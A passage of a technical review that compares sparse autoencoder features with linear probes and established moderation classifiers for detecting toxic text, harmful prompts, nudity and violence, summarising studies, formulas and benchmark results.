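These probes used only the last token, whereas Anthropic's best results came from pooling, so the researchers tried pooling too. SAE probes on the last token had beaten the ordinary ones 2.2% of the time. On a sample of 60 datasets, taking each feature's maximum raised this to 19.6%. But the ordinary probes were still limited to the last token. Anthropic had pooled its raw activations by taking the maximum of each number in the vector, which works poorly because those numbers have little meaning individually. A better baseline learns which tokens to attend to:

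$$\text{score} = \sum_t a_t\,(x_t\cdot v), \qquad a_t = \frac{e^{x_t\cdot q}}{\sum_s e^{x_s\cdot q}}$$

Here $x_t$ is the activation at token $t$, the learned vector $q$ determines how much weight each token gets, and $v$ scores the token's content. Adding this probe to the baselines reduced the SAE probes' win rate to 8.7%. Similarly, an image filter that takes a feature's maximum over 196 patches has an unfair advantage over a probe that uses only the patch average. A fair baseline would learn which patches matter.

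Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoder Features for Classifications and Transferability*, reached a more favourable conclusion. They summed each feature's activations over the prompt, set the sum to 1 if it exceeded 1 and to 0 otherwise, and trained a linear classifier on all the features. They report that this classifier beat probes on raw activations in most of their tasks, which included detecting toxic text and jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). But their probes used only the last token. Even so, the results for toxic text in several languages were nearly tied. At the best layer of the Gemma 2 9B model, the features had an F1 of 0.794 and the probe 0.792. At an earlier layer, the probe had 0.772 and the features 0.759.

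The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) concludes that the favourable and unfavourable results need not contradict each other, because the studies differ in pooling, choice of features, classifiers and baselines. It warns against attributing the whole disagreement to pooling.

### Image classifiers

The comparisons on images concern ordinary objects and scenes, except for ConceptScope's predictions of picture attributes and some detectors built for image generators. The most direct comparison is in *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (Olson, Hinck and colleagues, 2025). They trained SAEs on the final embeddings of three image encoders, then trained linear classifiers on either the embeddings or the SAE features to sort pictures into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. Using the features instead of the embeddings raised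 accuracy from 79.67% to 81.85% for CLIP and from 83.23% to 83.84% for DINOv2, but lowered it from 80.14% to 78.28% for ResNet, an older network.

The CLIP gain may partly reflect the experimental set-up. Both classifiers used the same training settings, and the researchers acknowledge that extensive tuning, which they lacked the resources to do, might have improved the baseline. They had also trained the SAEs on ImageNet, which they think made its categories easier to learn. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) reports the opposite result in a smaller comparison with 100 categories, where accuracy was 86.93% for CLIP embeddings and 84.87% for SAE features. SAEs therefore seem able to keep most of the information a classifier needs to recognise common objects, with accuracy rising or falling by a couple of percentage points.

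*CFM* gives some support for using the maximum when pooling features over patches. Its classifier receives both the maximum and the average of each feature, but the maximum alone did as well on ImageNet and only 0.4% worse on Places365, a dataset of scenes. The labels in both datasets describe what a picture mainly shows, so neither dataset tests whether the maximum helps with small prohibited details.

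Gallifant and colleagues also tried applying text features to images. PaliGemma 2 is a vision-language model built on Gemma 2, so they passed its activations through an SAE trained on Gemma's text activations and used the resulting features to classify everyday objects, flowers and Indian dishes. Summing the activations and converting them to ones and zeros, which had worked for text, also gave the best results overall for images. They compared ways of pooling features, so the results don't show whether an ordinary probe would have done better. The researchers call the experiment preliminary.

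Another experiment tested which text features pictures activate in a different vision-language model. A feature labelled as underwater animals and marine research activated on 88 of 100 dolphin pictures, and one labelled as cloud computing activated on 89 of 100 cloud pictures. The second feature might detect clouds well, but someone searching the labels for weather would not have chosen it.

### The case that a probe must win

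An SAE computes its features from the activation, so they cannot contain anything the activation lacks. Since the reconstruction is imperfect, they usually contain less. If $\hat{x}$ is the reconstruction of an activation $x$ and $e$ is the error, a probe with weights $w$ computes

$$w\cdot x = w\cdot \hat{x} + w\cdot e$$

A linear classifier on the features can reproduce the first term, because $\hat{x}$ is a weighted sum of features plus a constant, but it generally cannot reproduce the second. Even a very small error may contain most of the information needed to detect a rare category. If the difference between violent and harmless pictures made up 0.1% of the variation in CLIP's embeddings, an SAE could lose all of it and still capture 99.9% of the variation.

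A 2025 Google DeepMind study measured this loss. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues trained classifiers to detect harmful intent in prompts to a version of Gemma 2 9B, including prompts with jailbreaks added. They trained on 4,046 examples and used two test sets. The first was similar to the training data, and the second had 3,850 examples, with prompts from other sources and jailbreaks that were not in the training data. An ordinary linear probe had an AUC of 1.0 on the first set and about 0.999 on the second.

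They then trained the same kind of probe on the SAE's reconstructions. Its AUC was only 0.0018 lower on the familiar set, but 0.048 lower on the unfamiliar one, where the share of harmful–harmless pairs ranked in the wrong order rose from roughly 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 20. Training the SAE further on chat data reduced that drop to 0.039. Tests on familiar prompts alone would have suggested that the SAE lost nothing important.

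Anthropic's study also supports this. When a classifier did worse with features than with raw activations, adding the SAE's reconstruction error to its inputs closed the gap. Surprisingly, a classifier using only the error did about as well as one using the features. Bricken and colleagues suggest that the sparsity penalty shrinks the feature activations, which leaves a little of every feature in the error.

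Better reconstruction does not reliably make a better classifier, though. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* compares eight SAE designs released between 2023 and 2024 and finds only a slight, statistically insignificant improvement with newer ones. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing* suggests that reconstruction error may be a poor guide to performance on practical tasks.

The argument implies only that the best possible classifier on the activations is at least as good as the best possible one on the features, and a linear probe need not be the best possible classifier. A linear classifier on many features is somewhat more flexible than a linear probe on the activations, which might explain some of the CLIP gain that Olson and colleagues found. A small neural network on the raw activations would also be more flexible, so it belongs among the baselines.

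Removing information from an embedding can even make a probe more accurate. Ro and colleagues removed one group of features from CLIP's patch embeddings, the group whose activations changed most when the image crop was shifted. Linear probes on what remained classified ImageNet pictures more accurately than probes on the original embeddings in all three CLIP models tested.

A filter built on a single feature can also miss harms that depend on how things in a picture relate to each other. In *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence*, Zhou (2026) tested this with 355 pairs of construction pictures, made by pasting the same worker into a scene either near an excavator or well away from it, and examined the activations of the vision-language model Qwen2.5-VL. Single SAE features tracked whether a worker was present (AUC 0.857) and whether an excavator was present (0.826). The best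 single feature at the layer tested reached only 0.548 for whether the worker was near the excavator, barely better than guessing. A linear probe at the same layer reached 0.824.

Zhou concludes that the relation is spread over many features, so a classifier that combined them might recover it even though no single feature can. In moderation, a knife feature and a person feature could both activate on a picture of someone chopping vegetables and on one of someone threatening a cook. A rule that flags pictures with both features would not distinguish them.

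### When labels are scarce

The case for features over probes rests on settings where labels are few, the data differ from the training set, or people need to understand the classifier's mistakes. A probe on a 768-number CLIP embedding has 768 weights to learn, so with only 20 labelled pictures it could easily fit accidental patterns. Choosing one feature from an already trained dictionary should require far fewer labelled pictures.

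*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, the broadest test, varies the number of training examples from 2 to 1,024 and finds no size at which adding SAE probes meaningfully improves average performance. The same holds when positive examples make up anywhere from 5% to 95% of the data, and when up to half the training labels are wrong. One likely reason is that ordinary probes already include a penalty on large weights, which limits how closely they can fit a few examples. Gallifant and colleagues did find that features classified toxic text better as they reduced the training data, with F1 scores of 0.85 to 0.90 against 0.80 to 0.85, but they compared features only with last-token probes.

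*Qwen-Scope* (2026), a release of SAEs for Alibaba's Qwen language models, shows how little training a feature classifier can need. For each feature $f$, the Qwen team computed how much more often it activates on toxic texts than on clean ones:

$$\Delta_f = P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{toxic}) - P(f\text{ active}\mid\text{clean})$$

They kept between one and ten features with the largest differences and flagged a text if any of those features activated on any token. Nothing else required training. In English, this rule had an F1 above 0.90 on 1,000 test examples, and features beyond the first few added little. They originally used 4,000 labelled texts per language to choose the features, but a tenth of that data preserved about 99% of the performance, averaged over 13 languages.

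The experiment gives good evidence that a few features can work as a toxicity filter, but weaker evidence that they beat a probe, since it includes no trained probe for comparison. The 99% figure also comes from picking the layer that did best on the test examples, so it understates how many labels are needed. However, the team found a way to choose a nearly optimal layer from the discovery data alone.

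Half of the test examples were toxic, so the rule's precision was higher than it would be where toxic text is rare. If its precision and recall were both 90% on the test set, it would flag 10% of clean texts. On a platform where 1% of texts are toxic, only about 8% of its flags would then be correct.

A moderator with no labelled pictures cannot train a probe but can still choose a feature by name. In that case, CLIP's own text matching is a fairer baseline than a probe.

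### When the data changes

A feature for a general concept might keep working when the language or style of the data changes, while a probe could depend on incidental patterns in its training set. Anthropic's study has the most encouraging evidence for this. On synthetic prompts translated into other languages or rewritten in an encoding, the classifier trained on features had an AUC of 0.96, compared with 0.90 for the one trained on raw activations, a larger gap than on the original prompts.

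Later tests mostly found the opposite. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, SAE probes often did worse than ordinary ones on eight datasets with changed test data. One feature detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUC of 0.99, but its AUC fell to 0.64 after the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it did not activate on the French phrase. Dropping features that seemed irrelevant to the task raised the AUC of two SAE probes by 0.024 and 0.052, far less than they had lost, so most of the loss came from the relevant features.

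In experiments by Smith and colleagues, a set of about 20 SAE features did clearly worse than an ordinary probe on unfamiliar prompts, although the team had expected a small set of features to handle unfamiliar jailbreaks better. The set fit the training data well and was nearly perfect on familiar test data, while the best single feature could not fit even the training data well. The researchers suggest that harmful intent may not reduce to a few simple concepts, that the SAE may lack some of the relevant directions, or that it may represent misleading patterns just as well as the real ones. Partly because of these results, the team made basic SAE research a lower priority.

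*Qwen-Scope* found that toxicity features chosen on English texts worked well in Russian and French but much less well in Arabic, Chinese and especially Amharic.

For images, Olson and colleagues tested their ImageNet classifiers on four other collections with the same kinds of objects. The accuracies for CLIP were:

| Test pictures | Embeddings | SAE features |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs | 70.16% | 72.54% |
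| Pencil sketches | 53.50% | 53.83% |
| Photographs selected for being hard to classify | 42.07% | 39.56% |
| Paintings, cartoons and other artworks | 57.54% | 55.77% |

The features improved accuracy when the test images resembled the training images, but reduced it on the hard photographs and the artworks. With DINOv2, however, they helped on the hard photographs and lowered accuracy on artworks from 75.15% to 66.31%. A filter trained on photographs might therefore miss more drawn or painted sexual content if it used SAE features, though the study did not test that category.

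Probes can also fail badly. When Zhou applied his probe for near and far workers to unedited construction photographs, its AUC fell from 0.824 to 0.521. Even a filter that scores well on carefully constructed pictures needs to be tested on the kind of material it will screen.

### Finding and understanding errors

Features have the best record in exposing mistakes that don't show up in test scores. At Anthropic, Bricken and colleagues examined the features their bioweapons classifier relied on most and found one that counted as evidence of harmlessness only because it responded to a cue that happened to be more common in the harmless synthetic training prompts. When the researchers added versions of the cue to 300 harmful prompts, both classifiers rated almost all of them harmless. Cues found by studying the raw activations were far less effective.

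The features made the flaw visible, but the classifier trained on them was as easy to fool as the ordinary probe. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), a study of classifiers for malicious prompts, likewise finds that SAE features can pick up dataset-specific shortcuts.

Smith and colleagues at DeepMind had a similar experience when one of the features that best separated their harmful prompts from their harmless ones seemed to respond to question marks. Only the harmless set contained questions. They corrected this and other formatting differences before training the final classifiers, so the SAE probably contributed to the linear probe's near-perfect score. They doubt that they would have noticed the question marks using probes alone, unless they had checked the data by hand.

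Ordinary probes can also reveal such problems, with a little more work. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* describes a feature for ungrammatical sentences that often conflicted with the labels in a well-known grammar dataset. Many of the labels were wrong, and a majority vote of three language models differed from 25% of the labels in a sample of 1,000. But a logistic regression probe also picked out many of the mislabelled sentences. In another dataset, a feature revealed that AI-written texts tended to end in a full stop and human-written ones in a space. The researchers could find the same pattern with an ordinary probe by running it over 2.8 million tokens of general text and looking at what it responded to most.

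Features still had some advantages over ordinary probes. On the mislabelled sentences, the single grammar feature agreed with the corrected labels more often than a probe did. A dictionary also separates several causes of error that a probe would merge into one score, and public libraries of labelled features save the work of interpreting them.

A classifier's readability depends on its form as well as its inputs. A linear classifier on thousands of features is hard to follow, so Bricken and colleagues also tried decision trees, which classify an input by checking a short series of features to see which are active. Trees on features did better than trees on raw activations, but worse than the linear classifiers. A moderator who must justify each removal might accept the lower accuracy.

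*Position* (2025), a paper defending SAEs against the negative results, argues that those results concern concepts researchers had already chosen, and that SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts nobody thought to look for. A nudity filter detects a concept chosen in advance, so a labelled probe should be the default. Noticing that nearly all the harmless pictures used to train the filter are studio photographs would be a discovery task, for which the paper's argument favours SAEs.

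## Experiments on sexual and violent content in CLIP and image generators

Most experiments that apply feature methods to sexual and violent content use image generators that encode prompts with CLIP's text encoder. Stable Diffusion 1.4, the usual test model, turns a prompt into one vector per token. It then starts from random noise and removes the noise over about 50 steps. The vectors guide each step, so changing them changes the image.

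These experiments involve three tasks that are easy to confuse. Detection means deciding whether a prompt or picture contains content such as nudity, and moderators need it to screen uploads or training data. Suppression means changing a model so that it stops producing or representing nudity. Judging means checking the generated pictures, which researchers usually do with an existing classifier. A method can suppress nudity well without detecting it, for example by subtracting a nudity direction from every prompt.

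### Subtracting nudity from every prompt

Kim and Ghadiyaram (2025), in *Concept Steerers*, use a sparse autoencoder for suppression. They trained a TopK SAE with 3,072 features on the tenth of the text encoder's 12 layers. The training text came from I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), a collection of 4,703 prompts by real users that tend to produce inappropriate pictures. To remove nudity, they run a short list of words for it through the SAE and add the result to the user's prompt with a negative weight:

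$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda\, W_{\text{dec}}\, z_C$$

Here $x$ is the embedding of the user's prompt, $z_C$ is the SAE's code for the word list, and $\lambda$ is −0.5 for ordinary prompts and −0.7 for adversarial ones, which attackers design to get around safety measures. The method uses every feature the word list activates, so nobody has to find a nudity feature. It also has no threshold, so it applies the same subtraction to a prompt about a dog as to a prompt about a naked person.

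The table shows the share of pictures in which NudeNet detected nudity. The adversarial figure is an average over four collections. FID is the statistical distance between generated and real pictures, so lower is better, and it was measured on harmless captions.

| Method | I2P prompts | Adversarial prompts | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.4, unchanged | 17.8% | 88% | 16.7 |
| Negative prompt | 0.74% | 27% | 18.3 |
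| TraSCE | 0.45% | 5.8% | 17.4 |
| MACE | 1.51% | 1.7% | 16.8 |
| Concept Steerers | 0.36% | 4.3% | 18.7 |

A negative prompt just gives the generator a list of words to avoid. On I2P it did nearly as well as the SAE, whose advantage shows mainly on adversarial prompts. Even there MACE, which retrains part of the generator, did better, though its pictures matched harmless captions less closely. TraSCE, which adjusts the generation process instead, came close to Concept Steerers but took about five times as long per picture. (The paper's headline improvement of 20.01% is over another rival, SAFREE, but its own results table puts that gap at about 29 percentage points.)

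It is also unclear how much the dictionary contributes. The SAE's reconstruction of the word list is $\hat{x}_C = W_{\text{dec}} z_C + b_{\text{pre}}$, so the steering rule is the same as

$$x_{\text{steered}} = x + \lambda(\hat{x}_C - b_{\text{pre}})$$

If the reconstruction is good, this is close to subtracting half of the word list's centred embedding, which doesn't require an SAE. The main comparison doesn't include that simpler method. The share of I2P pictures with nudity changed little with dictionary size, staying between 0.36% and 0.53% as the dictionary grew from 3,072 to 49,152 features. The sparse code might still help by dropping incidental parts of the word list's embedding, but only a direct comparison could show that.

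Steering did little damage to harmless pictures. FID rose by about two points, and 22 volunteers who compared 50 pairs preferred the steered version 44.7% of the time and the original 44.9%.

### An SAE that decides when to erase

The method in *Sparse Autoencoder as a Zero-Shot Classifier for Concept Erasing* (Tian, Nan and colleagues, 2025) is closer to a filter, because it acts on a prompt only if the prompt seems to contain the target concept. The SAE reads the eighth layer of the same text encoder and has 524,288 features. The method selects the features that the target words activate most strongly, then discards any that also activate on a list of harmless concepts. For instance, "nudity" and "person" both involve the human body, so switching off a feature they share would damage ordinary pictures of people.

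The method multiplies the remaining features by a factor $s$, which is zero or negative, and reconstructs the embedding. If $F$ is the set of target features, $f_i$ their directions and $r$ the SAE's ordinary reconstruction error, the edited embedding $\hat{e}$ differs from the original $e$ by

$$e - \hat{e} = r + (1-s)\sum_{i\in F} z_i f_i$$

The sum is zero unless a target feature is active, so a large difference suggests that the prompt contains the target. The classifier puts a threshold on the squared length of this difference. (The paper's formula reverses the inequality, but its tests of different values of $s$ fit this reading.) A prompt classified as harmless keeps its original embedding, so it has no reconstruction error. The classifier is "zero-shot" in that it isn't trained on labelled prompts, but someone still has to supply the target words and the harmless list.

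Tian and colleagues measured the classifier's accuracy on celebrities and artists' styles. With the threshold set to catch every target and $s$ below −2, it correctly let through more than 95% of 10,000 prompts written by Stable Diffusion users. This is promising, but a celebrity's name is much easier to detect than nudity, which a prompt can imply without any particular word. For nudity, they report only the effect on the generated images, not the classifier's accuracy.

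That effect was large on I2P, where NudeNet's count of exposed body parts fell from 743 to 18 (the paper prints the first total as 73, but its row adds up to 743). The count includes armpits and feet, which few policies prohibit. Ten of the remaining 18 detections were male genitalia, up from seven with the unchanged generator, so the method failed on one of the most important categories despite the lower total. On harmless captions, FID barely changed and images matched their captions slightly less well.

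### Editing CLIP's weights

Both of these methods edit embeddings as they pass through the text encoder. Gentile, Dall'Asen and colleagues (2026), in *From Weights to Concepts*, edit the weights of CLIP's image encoder instead, and need no pictures to find the directions. Each attention head in a vision transformer has a matrix that determines what it copies from one patch to another. Singular value decomposition writes that matrix as a sum:

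$$W = \sum_i \sigma_i\, u_i v_i^{\top}$$

The head measures how much of direction $u_i$ its input contains and writes that amount, multiplied by $\sigma_i$, along direction $v_i$. The last four layers of the model have 4,096 such pairs. An algorithm describes each $v_i$ with five phrases from ConceptNet, a vocabulary of about 1.35 million entries. The 15,000-word list used by SpLiCE leaves out unsafe terms, according to Gentile and colleagues, so a moderator who used SpLiCE unmodified would have no entry for many of the things they wanted to find.

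The language model GPT-5-mini then rates each set of phrases from 1 to 5 for how closely it relates to seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. A rating of 4 or 5 sets $\sigma_i$ to zero, which removes the direction. A rating of 3 sets $\sigma_i$ to −1, which reverses the direction.

The test used ViSU, a dataset in which each harmless picture and caption has an unsafe counterpart. Given a picture or caption, the model searches a pool of safe and unsafe items, and succeeds if the matching safe item is among its top ten results. The last column shows results for Safe-CLIP, an encoder that other researchers retrained for safety.

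| Query | Original | After the edit | Safe-CLIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe caption | 75.1% | 74.5% | 69.2% |
| Safe picture | 77.0% | 77.3% | 73.9% |
| Unsafe caption | 29.3% | 29.5% | 46.3% |
| Unsafe picture | 38.9% | 40.4% | 62.3% |

The edit did almost no harm to safe queries but helped little with unsafe ones. Safe-CLIP did far better on unsafe queries, although it started from a different version of CLIP, so the columns aren't strictly comparable. The edit changes only the image encoder, which may be why results for unsafe captions improved least. The technique can work. When the same researchers removed directions related to backgrounds, accuracy on the hardest group in a bird-recognition test rose from 47.9% to 70.6%. Perhaps CLIP spreads unsafe content over more directions, or over parts of the network the edit didn't touch. When a language model labels a direction as violent, that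 is weak evidence that removing the direction will get rid of violent content.

### Retraining the encoder

Safe-CLIP began a line of work in 2023 that changes the whole encoder without using dictionary features. Training moves the embedding of an unsafe picture or caption towards the original CLIP embedding of its safe counterpart, while keeping the embeddings of safe items close to where they were. Since many generators share the same few text encoders, one retrained encoder can work in several of them.

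In *ShieldCLIP*, Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) found a flaw in the earlier training data. Collecting real unsafe pictures raises ethical problems, so researchers use a language model to rewrite a harmless caption around a harmful concept and an image generator to draw the result. Safe-CLIP treated everything made this way as unsafe. When Poppi and colleagues labelled captions and pictures separately in a new collection of 195,000 examples, only one of the two was unsafe in 39% of the generated pairs, and both were safe in another 9%. A caption about fraud, for example, can lead to a picture of an ordinary office. ShieldCLIP moves only the captions and pictures labelled unsafe.

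On I2P prompts, 38.1% of the pictures from the unchanged Stable Diffusion 1.4 were judged harmful, compared with 21.8% with Safe-CLIP and 3.5% with ShieldCLIP. With SDXL, a larger generator, ShieldCLIP reduced the share from 33.6% to 4.6%.

A successfully retrained encoder would be a poor choice for filtering or auditing, though, because the retraining is designed to place a violent picture near a peaceful one. This removes the difference that a dictionary feature or linear probe would need, so an auditor should use the original encoder.

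### Detectors that learn dense directions

Most detectors in this area learn a direction from labelled examples instead of using a dictionary. The direction is dense, meaning it can use every number in the activation vector.

Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *AEIOU*, learn one direction for each attention head in the text encoder. They noticed that harmful and harmless prompts overlap in CLIP's final text embedding but separate more clearly in some individual heads. For each head they compute

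$$u = S_w^{-1}(\mu_{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_{\text{safe}})$$

where the $\mu$ terms are the average outputs for the two groups and $S_w$ measures the variation within each group. This favours directions along which the groups differ but their members vary little. A prompt's score is its projection on these directions, averaged over all heads, and the detector flags scores above a threshold.

After training on 2,000 prompts, AEIOU caught 98.3% of the harmful test prompts and flagged 0.85% of the harmless ones. OpenAI's text moderation service caught 29.8% and flagged 0.1%. With both at a 1% false-positive rate, AEIOU caught 98.4% of the harmful prompts and OpenAI's service caught 49.7%. With only ten training prompts, AEIOU caught 91.7% of the harmful prompts and flagged 2.8% of the harmless ones.

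Much of this gap may come from the test set. The harmless prompts were all COCO captions, filtered to remove any with sensitive words. Nearly half of the harmful prompts came from I2P, where prompts often include terms for artistic or photographic style. A detector could separate the two partly by style, much as Smith and colleagues' features separated harmful from harmless prompts by their question marks. AEIOU flagged over 96% of I2P prompts, yet in Poppi and colleagues' experiments only 38% of the pictures that Stable Diffusion 1.4 made from I2P prompts were judged harmful. Both figures can be right, because some prompts produce harmful pictures only occasionally, but they suggest that AEIOU would flag many harmless requests written in the same style. The comparison also puts OpenAI's service at a disadvantage, because it classifies the text and not the picture the text might produce.

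AEIOU also responds to harmful meaning. When Wang and colleagues deleted the words it identified as most harmful from 100 explicit prompts, the number of prompts that produced unsafe pictures fell from 87 to 5.

In October 2026, Li, Wu and colleagues ran a better-controlled test in *When Guidance Becomes a Guard*. Their detector uses the generator's activations as it produces an image. At each step, most generators compute their activations twice, once with the prompt and once without it, and use the difference to strengthen the prompt's influence. The detector takes this difference at steps 5, 10 and 15 of 50. It summarises each channel by its average and typical size, compresses the result to 128 numbers and applies logistic regression. Each detector needs only 144 examples of the unwanted concept and 256 harmless ones, none of them adversarial.

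Li and colleagues compared seven detectors on five generators, setting every threshold so that 5% of harmless prompts were flagged, which is much fairer than using the thresholds each developer chose. Averaged over nudity and violence, their detector caught 92.4% to 95.8% of unsafe prompts, depending on the generator. The best rival on each generator was 4 to 16 percentage points lower. Logistic regression also did better on average than the more complex classifiers they tried on the same activations, which fits earlier evidence that simple probes are hard to beat.

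If 1% of a service's prompts were unsafe and a detector had 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate, only 16% of the prompts it flagged would be unsafe. The 5% figure is also imprecise because it is based on 300 harmless prompts, of which at most 15 could be flagged. The true rate could plausibly be between 3% and 8%.

The researchers then tested the detector on 1,600 harmless prompts chosen because they resemble unsafe ones. After adapting to 200 similar prompts, the detector flagged 5.3% of the 1,600 on Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 8.3% on the newer Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium. An ordinary text classifier without this adaptation flagged 38.4%. Moderators most need to know how a detector handles harmless prompts like these, and AEIOU's test set had few of them.

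Neither detector works on uploaded photographs as it stands, since one needs a prompt and the other needs a generator that is partway through producing an image. The studies show that CLIP's text encoder and the generators represent sexual and violent content clearly enough for a linear classifier to detect it. They did not test an SAE, so they leave open whether a dictionary would have a separate feature for that content.

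### When the judge also supplies the labels

The suppression results depend on the classifiers used to evaluate the images, usually NudeNet for nudity and Q16 for violence and other disturbing content. If these classifiers also label the training data, the evaluation is circular.

Poppi and colleagues used the same two classifiers, NudeNet and Q16, to label ShieldCLIP's training data and to count harmful pictures in the main tests. They labelled a generated picture unsafe if either classifier flagged it. If Q16 fails to flag a certain kind of injury, pictures of it would enter the training data as safe, the encoder would learn to preserve them, and Q16 would miss them again in the final count. The encoder would get a perfect score for that kind of injury without suppressing any of it.

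The dataset's own evaluation shows how this inflates scores. By construction, the NudeNet and Q16 labels mark 100% of the pictures in its unsafe set as harmful, but GPT-4 judged only 85.1% of them harmful. In a check of 1,000 generated pairs, people agreed with 81% of the picture labels. With a judge that differs from people this often, ShieldCLIP's 3.5% and the 3.9% of its closest rival, DES, are effectively tied. Judge error is much less likely to explain the large drop from 38.1%. The researchers also repeated the test with a different classifier, LlavaGuard, and asked people to compare pictures, which is the right way to address this problem.

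*Concept Steerers* has a milder version of the problem. Its SAE was trained on unlabelled prompts, so NudeNet had no part in training. But Kim and Ghadiyaram report results for the layer, dictionary size and steering strength that gave the lowest NudeNet score on I2P, which is also one of the test sets. These settings may score well partly because NudeNet misses some of the nudity in the resulting images. Choosing the settings on other prompts, and having people check a sample of the images NudeNet passed, would show how large this effect is.

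AEIOU does not use NudeNet, but it has a related weakness. Its main test labels prompts as harmful according to the collection they came from, so the detector is scored as correct for recognising the collection, whether or not the prompt would lead to a harmful picture.

### The missing comparison

None of these studies compares SAE features with moderation classifiers on the same labelled unsafe images. Such a test would not be hard to design. It would use real pictures selected without any of the competing methods and labelled by people under a written policy. Many of the harmless pictures would resemble unsafe ones, such as images of surgery, breastfeeding, classical paintings, swimwear and butchers' shops.

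The experiment would compare the best single feature, a small group of features, a linear probe on the same CLIP embeddings, CLIP's own text matching, and established moderation classifiers. Each method would use the same set of labelled pictures, separate from the test set, to choose its features, weights and threshold. The features should come from several training runs on pictures that had not already been filtered to remove nudity and gore.

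The comparison should use matched false-positive rates well below 5%. With 100,000 harmless pictures, a filter with a 0.1% false-positive rate would raise about 100 false alarms, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20% of its true value. With 1,000 unsafe pictures in a category, a measured recall of 80% would be accurate to within about 2.5 percentage points.

The results should also show which unsafe pictures each method missed. A feature that caught only 60% of injuries would do worse than a classifier that caught 90%, but it would still be worth running alongside the classifier if it caught half of the injuries the classifier missed without adding many false alarms.

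## Benchmarks of established moderation classifiers

Nobody has tested dictionary features and moderation classifiers on the same unsafe images, so the next best evidence is how well the classifiers do on public benchmarks. The best classifiers have an F1 between 0.8 and 0.9 on sexual content and a little over 0.7 on violence, and a useful feature would have to come close to that. The standard is much lower for following a policy that changes, because most guard models do little better than guessing at it.

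### Older classifiers on UnsafeBench

Qu, Shen and colleagues (2024) built *UnsafeBench* from real pictures in LAION-5B, a public collection of 5.85 billion captioned web images, and AI-generated ones in Lexica, an online gallery. They searched both with 158 phrases based on the 11 categories in OpenAI's content policy for its DALL·E image generator. Two of the researchers labelled each picture as safe, unsafe or unclear, and a third labelled it if they disagreed. After they removed the unclear pictures, 10,146 remained, 40% of them unsafe.

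The safe pictures had all turned up in searches for harmful content, so they are harder to classify than ordinary uploads. The researchers' agreement on the labels was 0.47, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so some of the classifiers' "errors" are on pictures that people also disagree about.

Apart from NudeNet, the older classifiers all use CLIP embeddings. Q16 compares a picture's embedding with two learned text embeddings, one for morally positive content and one for negative. Stable Diffusion's safety filter checks for 20 concepts such as "nude". MultiHeaded and the NSFW ("not safe for work") detector that LAION uses are trained heads, so they are the most similar of these classifiers to the linear probes discussed earlier. The table gives F1 scores, with a dash where a classifier doesn't cover the category or has no reported score.

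| Classifier | Sexual | Violence | Shocking | Self-harm | Hate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NudeNet | 0.624 | – | – | – | – |
| NSFW detector | 0.738 | – | – | – | – |
| MultiHeaded | 0.757 | 0.426 | 0.749 | – | 0.292 |
| Stable Diffusion's filter | 0.785 | – | – | – | – |
| Q16 | – | 0.648 | 0.784 | 0.483 | 0.533 |
| GPT-4V | 0.847 | 0.738 | 0.839 | 0.590 | 0.423 |
| Llama Guard | 0.446 | 0.132 | 0.340 | 0.235 | 0 |
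| ShieldGemma 2 | 0.729 | 0.575 | 0.439 | 0.150 | 0.241 |
| QwenGuard-7B | 0.512 | 0.500 | 0.742 | 0.596 | 0.263 |
| SafeGuard-VL | 0.890 | 0.705 | 0.790 | 0.552 | 0.506 |

The last four rows are vision-language guard models that Piao and colleagues tested in 2026: Meta's Llama Guard, Google's ShieldGemma, QwenGuard (a version of LlavaGuard built on Alibaba's Qwen models), and their own SafeGuard-VL. They copied the older classifiers' scores instead of rerunning those classifiers, so small differences between the two groups mean little.

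The simple CLIP-based detectors did surprisingly well on sexual content. All three beat NudeNet by more than 0.1, and they did at least as well as every guard model except SafeGuard-VL. This is encouraging for dictionary features, because it shows that CLIP embeddings contain most of what a nudity filter needs. A nudity feature would have to score about 0.75 to match a simple trained head.

Training data makes a large difference. The NSFW detector, trained on real pictures, scored 0.783 on real sexual images and 0.678 on generated ones. MultiHeaded, trained on generated pictures, scored higher on generated images (0.815) than on real ones (0.692).

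None of these scores would translate into good precision on rare content. In the hate category, Q16 missed 31% of the unsafe pictures and flagged 17% of the safe ones, while GPT-4V missed 14% and flagged 43%. If 1% of a platform's pictures were hateful and the rest were as tricky as the benchmark's, about 4% of Q16's flags would be correct and 2% of GPT-4V's. (UnsafeBench contains no CSAM, so it is no guide to specialised detectors such as OpenAI's CSAM classifier.)

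### LlavaGuard's test set

*LlavaGuard* (Helff, Friedrich et al., 2024) started from the Socio-Moral Image Database, which consists largely of violent and hateful scenes, and added pictures from Google and Bing until each of nine categories had at least 100. People then gave each picture a category and one of four ratings, from "generally safe" to "highly unsafe". To test whether a model follows its policy, the dataset also repeats some unsafe pictures with a policy that permits their category, so the correct answer becomes "safe". The test set has 824 examples.

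LlavaGuard-7B scored 90.8% on balanced accuracy, the average of a model's accuracy on safe and on unsafe examples. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 72.9%, Q16 69.7%, and the late-2024 version of OpenAI's omni-moderation model 66.9%. Two filters for sexual content scored about 50%, no better than guessing, because they don't cover most of the nine categories. Llama Guard 3 also scored 50%, because it labeled almost everything safe and caught only 0.6% of the unsafe examples.

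The test's policy score can reward a model for answering "safe" even if it isn't following the policy. The score combines balanced accuracy with the share of policy exceptions a model gets right. The right answer to every exception is "safe", so a model that always answers "safe" gets them all right. This is how Llama Guard 3 scored 66.9, above omni-moderation's 60.2.

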